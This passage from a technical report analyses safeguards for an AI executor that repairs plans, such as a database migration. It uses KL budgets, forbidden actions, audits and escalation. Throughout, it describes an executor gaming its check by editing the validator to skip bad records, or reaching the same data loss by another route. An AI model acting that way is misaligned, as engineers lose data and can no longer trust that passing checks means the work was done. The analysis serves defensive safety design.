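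Some planning systems already allow repairs of this kind. *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates a written request into a formal planning problem, then calls specialized repair agents until a validator accepts a plan. Some agents can change the starting state, the goal or the action definitions, and the validator checks the plan against the changed version. The system needs this freedom because the first translation is often wrong, but a repair can then pass validation by making the problem easier. The component that chooses between agents learns from runs that the validator accepted. A language-model judge also filters those runs, and it is the only safeguard in training against learning from a plan that solves the wrong problem.

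To apply a KL budget, the executor needs a reference policy over repairs. The last column of the table gives one, which might describe a cautious engineer who usually asks and edits the validator once in 1,000 repairs. With q = 0.001 in the two-action formula from the start of this report, a budget of 1 nat lets the executor edit the validator up to about 22% of the time.

Over ten repairs, the way the executor counts its budget makes a large difference.

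| Constraint | Highest chance of at least one validator edit in ten repairs |
|---|---|
| Follow the reference policy exactly | 1.0% |
| 1 nat for each repair | 92% |
| 1 nat shared by all ten | 36% |
| Validator edits excluded | 0% |

The value in the second row is 1 − 0.78¹⁰. For the third row, the reference policy's probability of making at least one such edit in ten repairs is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1.0%. Grouping outcomes can't increase KL divergence, so the same two-action formula applies to the event "at least one edit", and a divergence of 1 nat can raise its probability to about 36%.

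The improvement comes from the smaller total. If the ten repairs shared 10 nats, the executor could guarantee at least one validator edit, because that takes only 4.6 nats.

### Where the comparison with policies breaks down

The reference probabilities are the weakest part of this calculation, because an approved plan doesn't supply any. As explained earlier, every repair is at infinite KL from the plan itself, so someone has to collect repairs from trusted engineers or a trusted planner and count how often each kind occurs. To show with 95% confidence that at most one repair in 1,000 edits the validator, a reviewer would have to examine about 3,000 repairs and find none that do. The repairs also have to be grouped into sensible categories, because there are thousands of ways to write a corrected parser, and each would look extremely unlikely if counted separately.

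KL divergence is also an average, so an executor can stay within a KL limit and still damage the engineer's one database. If a 1-nat limit applies to each kind of failure separately, an executor that always responds to a given failure in the same way can't choose the validator edit, because making that edit certain takes ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. But if the limit applies to the average over all failures, the executor can follow the reference policy most of the time and still edit the validator whenever records are garbled, provided garbled records account for no more than about one failure in seven. Every migration with garbled records would then lose data, even though the average stays within the limit.

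One way to avoid averaging is to reject any chosen repair whose probability under the reference policy is below a fixed minimum. A minimum of 1% would exclude the validator edit in every case. It would also exclude every good repair that the reference policy rarely makes, including the right response to a new kind of failure.

An executor may also search for a repair instead of learning a policy. This removes one reason for closeness, because a planner that can check the whole new plan doesn't rely on estimates from the current policy's data. But search makes the other problem worse, because it can go straight to an untried repair, whereas reinforcement learning has to sample a behaviour before reinforcing it. If the executor draws candidates from the reference policy and takes the one that finishes with the fewest added steps, it will edit the validator whenever that edit is among them.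 If each candidate has a 0.1% chance of being that edit, the chance that at least one is rises from 1% with ten candidates to 9.5% with 100 and 63% with 1,000, and an exhaustive search always finds it.

The executor can also change the validator. In the experiments on imperfect verifiers, the model could exploit the verifier's mistakes but couldn't change the verifier. The theorems about proxy rewards assume a fixed reward function, so they apply to plan repair only if something outside the executor's control keeps the validator fixed.

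### Design rules for the executor

The results for policies suggest seven rules, and the table gives the status of each. "Inferred" means that the rule depends mainly on the analogy between policies and plans. The other rules are supported by proofs or measurements, but these concern policies, so applying them to plans still relies partly on the analogy.

| Rule | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Measure changes from the approved plan | Inferred | Small steps from a moving anchor can add up to a large change |
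| Share one budget across repairs | Proven for policies | Total KL limits the chance of at least one rare action |
| Measure effects as well as steps | Measured | Occupancy penalties beat action penalties in several simulators |
| Forbid named actions | Proven for policies | An action with zero reference probability stays at zero under any finite KL |
| Bound the repair score | Proven for policies | A small KL can't produce a large gain in a bounded score |
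| Audit accepted repairs | Measured | Audits corrected a small language model on one task |
| Escalate when no close repair exists | Inferred | Proofs about asking for help cover idealized or restricted agents |

Suppose the engineer allows three added steps, and correcting the parser uses all three. If the second copy then runs out of disk space, the executor must add storage and copy again, which brings the total to five. An executor that compares each repair with the latest version of the plan would count only two new steps and continue. One that compares it with the approved plan would have to ask the engineer, even though both repairs are sound. This problem grows with the number of separate faults. In the itineraries with two or three lost bookings, a limit of one edit would block every valid repair.

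The benefit of resetting the reference policy in language-model training seems to depend on the path that gradient training takes. It is therefore little reason to let an executor that searches for a repair reset its own anchor.

A shared budget restricts good repairs along with bad ones. The reference policy corrects the parser 20% of the time. With 1 nat for a single repair, the executor can raise this to 86%. If ten failures all need the same correction and share 1 nat, it can average only about 40%. In this example, sharing the budget reduces the risk of a validator edit from 92% to 36%, but it also more than halves how often the executor can make the right repair.

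Forbidding the validator edit requires a much smaller change to the policy. Removing the edit from the reference policy and rescaling the other probabilities produces a KL divergence of only 0.001 nats. But the rule blocks a good repair when the validator itself is wrong. If the validator were wrong in one of every 20 validation failures, the executor would have to ask a person in those cases.

However, an executor banned from one named action can still get the same result another way. The next table shows whether each of five repairs satisfies three rules: at most three added steps, no edits to any check, and no missing records.

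| Repair | Steps added | Edits a check | Records missing | Decision | Correct decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the parser | 3 | No | 0 | Allow | Yes |
| Make the validator skip bad records | 2 | Yes | 400 | Block | Yes |
| Make the parser drop bad records | 3 | No | 400 | Block | Yes |
| Make the parser replace garbled fields with blanks | 3 | No | 0 | Allow | No |
| Drop bad records known to be old test data | 3 | No | 400 | Block | No |

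The third repair does the same damage as the second without changing the validator, and only the record count stops it. The fourth keeps every record but loses some of the contents, and it passes if the validator accepts blank fields. Comparing the fields with the snapshot would catch it. The last repair is harmless, but the executor can't determine that unless someone has told it which records matter. Measuring more effects catches more bad repairs, but it also blocks more repairs that change those effects for a legitimate reason.

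The executor should measure effects as they will be at the end of the plan. Just after the validator edit, the old database still contains all 2 million good records, and the loss becomes hard to reverse only when the last step deletes them.

Developers also have to express such rules precisely. Dantas and colleagues tested how well language models translate planning problems into a formal language. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning, although one model produced valid syntax 96.1% of the time. An engineer should therefore read the formal rule before the executor relies on it.

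A pass-or-fail score gives the executor no reason to search for extremes, but it gives the corrected parser and the edited validator the same score. If the executor draws from the reference policy until a repair finishes the migration and passes, it corrects the parser about 200 times as often as it edits the validator. If it also prefers the fewest added steps, it chooses the validator edit whenever the search finds it. Plan distance is therefore safer as a limit than as a score to minimize. A pass-or-fail score doesn't block any good repairs, but it gives the executor no way to prefer the faster of two sound ones.

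Redrawing until something passes removes most of the caution of the engineer behind this reference policy, because she asks for help in 79.9% of cases and the executor discards those answers. If the executor accepts "stop and ask" as a final answer, it edits the validator in 0.1% of cases instead of 0.5%, but it completes only about a fifth of the migrations without help.

Random audits are slow to find errors this rare. If about one in 200 accepted repairs edits the validator, an auditor would have to check roughly 600 to have a 95% chance of seeing one that does. The executor can make audits more useful by sending a person every repair that changes a parser or a check. That person should review the repair before the old copy is deleted, while the review can still prevent the loss. This delays good repairs but blocks them only if the reviewer makes a mistake.

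Once the executor escalates, it should lose permission to continue until a person answers, because the customer-service study suggests that an agent whose action is merely blocked may look for another route. How often this interrupts people depends on how well the executor finds close repairs. In the itineraries with several lost bookings, hierarchical repair failed in 11% of cases and local editing in 24.5% to 33%, depending on the language model. If each failure had led to a question, travellers would have been interrupted in that share of cases even though a valid repair existed.

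An executor also has to recognize when no valid repair exists. Yuan and colleagues tested seven configurations on 125 trips that required a hotel when none was available. Five configurations identified at least 98% of these trips as impossible, but the other two identified only 68% and 48%. A fixed limit on time and attempts would make the executor stop even when it doesn't recognize that no repair exists. When it stops, it should show the engineer the closest repairs it rejected and the rule that blocked each one. She can then approve removing the old test records, since the executor had no way to know that this was harmless.
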